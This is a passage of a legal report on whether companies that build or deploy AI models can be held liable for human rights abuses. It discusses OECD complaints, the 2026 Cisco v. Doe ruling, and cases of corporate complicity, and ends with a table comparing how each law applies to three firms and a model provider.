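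Companies outside the arms and surveillance industries also face such complaints. The Bahrain Institute for Rights and Democracy complained about HPower Group, an events company, because of its ties to the Bahraini authorities. The UK National Contact Point's *Final statement* records that mediation ended with the company promising to adopt a human rights policy. A deployer could expect a similar result, such as promising to improve its checks.

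Firm C is more exposed. If it built a tool to find asylum seekers for an agency with a known record of abuse, its position would resemble Gamma's. The provider would have a defence like BT's if it had supplied a standard model, but a weaker one if it had adapted the model for targeting.

### Cisco v. Doe

Victims who want compensation usually have to sue. For decades, foreign victims of abuse sued in American courts under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. On 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court all but ended these suits in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026).

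The plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned. They alleged that Cisco, an American network equipment maker, had designed much of China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system. They said Cisco had promised in its marketing to serve the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its engineers in California had built tools to identify individual followers online. Police, they alleged, then used the information to arrest and torture them. A trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023.

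The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Cisco on the 1789 statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases can disrupt foreign policy. Because people could not sue over the abuse itself, they also could not sue a company for helping with it. The court left open claims for the three offenses that lawyers associated with the statute in 1789: piracy, violations of safe conduct and attacks on the rights of ambassadors.

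One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. That act allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture, and eight of the nine justices agreed that this wording does not cover people who only assist.

The court did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether such conduct would be lawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that everyone agreed the conduct, if proved, would violate international law. *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) criticises the ruling for making it harder to hold American companies to account for abuses abroad. David Scheffer, who wrote it, is a former US ambassador for war crimes issues and had supported the plaintiffs in a brief.

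If these laws give no claim against a company accused of building a surveillance system for the purpose of persecution, they give none against Firm A. They also would not help victims of Firm C's border agency sue Firm C for assisting the agency. Claims under other laws, such as a state's ordinary law on injuries, may still be possible.

### Complicity in war crimes

People who run companies can face criminal charges. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy, who had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz knowing that the SS used it to kill people. It acquitted a technician at the firm after hearing that he had no influence over the sales. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals for mustard gas. Both products had harmless uses, but that is no defence for a seller who knows about the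 crime.

The test for aiding a crime varies by court. International tribunals have generally asked whether the accused gave help that had a substantial effect on the crime, knowing it would assist the crime. The International Criminal Court requires that the accused act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. It can try only individuals, but some countries, including France, can also prosecute companies.

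In 2021, France's highest criminal court held that the cement maker Lafarge could face charges of complicity in crimes against humanity for paying armed groups in Syria, including the Islamic State. It reasoned that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation with a purely criminal purpose can be enough for complicity, even if the payer only wants to keep its business running.

Firm A's position is very different from Lafarge's. An AI provider is not a criminal organisation, and Firm A's small fee for a lawful service has no substantial effect on any attack. Firm A also does not know of any particular crime that its money would assist and, like the acquitted technician, has no control over the sales. The same reasons apply to Firm B, although it pays more.

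American law on aiding terrorism leads to a similar answer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their platforms. The companies knew the group used them, but they had offered it the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Firm A's connection to any attack is more remote, since it provides nothing to the army.

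Providers and firms like Firm C have more reason to take legal advice. In December 2025 the Abolitionist Law Center and six other campaign groups warned Microsoft that it might face civil and criminal liability over its services to the Israeli military (*International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*, 2025). Their warning was an allegation, not a ruling. A prosecutor would have to show what the company knew and how much its services helped with a particular crime. That would be easier if company engineers had worked on a targeting system after credible reports of unlawful attacks, or if Firm C had kept updating a tool that it knew officers were using to send people back to face torture.

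The table sets out how each law or procedure applies to the three firms and to a provider that sells to an army.

| Law or procedure | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French duty of vigilance law | Too small | Covered if its head office is in France; must check the provider's work for its shop | Covered only if very large and French | Arguable for a very large French provider; American providers are outside |
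| German supply chain act | Too small | Covered if it has 1,000 staff in Germany | Same test | Same test, but an army's use is outside |
| Norwegian Transparency Act | Probably too small, but can send requests | Must answer requests if it sells and pays tax in Norway | Same, if it passes the size test | Same; may have to answer about harm from military sales, except classified information |
| EU AI Act | Entitled to model documentation | Entitled to it only if it builds its own system | Entitled to it; extra duties if its tool is high-risk | Must document its model; exclusively military systems are exempt |
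| Council of Europe convention | No direct duties | No direct duties | No direct duties | No direct duties; national defence is excluded |
| GDPR | Responsible for its shoppers' data | Responsible for its shoppers' data | Responsible for personal data it handles | Responsible for personal data it handles; little use if the model runs on an army's network |
| NCP complaint | Could succeed over missing checks or users' data, if Firm A counts as multinational | Could succeed over missing checks or users' data | Could succeed over its sale to the agency | Stronger if it adapted the model for the army |
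| Alien Tort Statute and Torture Victim Protection Act | No claim for aiding abuse | No claim for aiding abuse | No claim for aiding abuse | No claim for aiding abuse |
| Criminal complicity | Very remote | Very remote | Possible if it knowingly gave substantial help | Possible if it knowingly gave substantial help |
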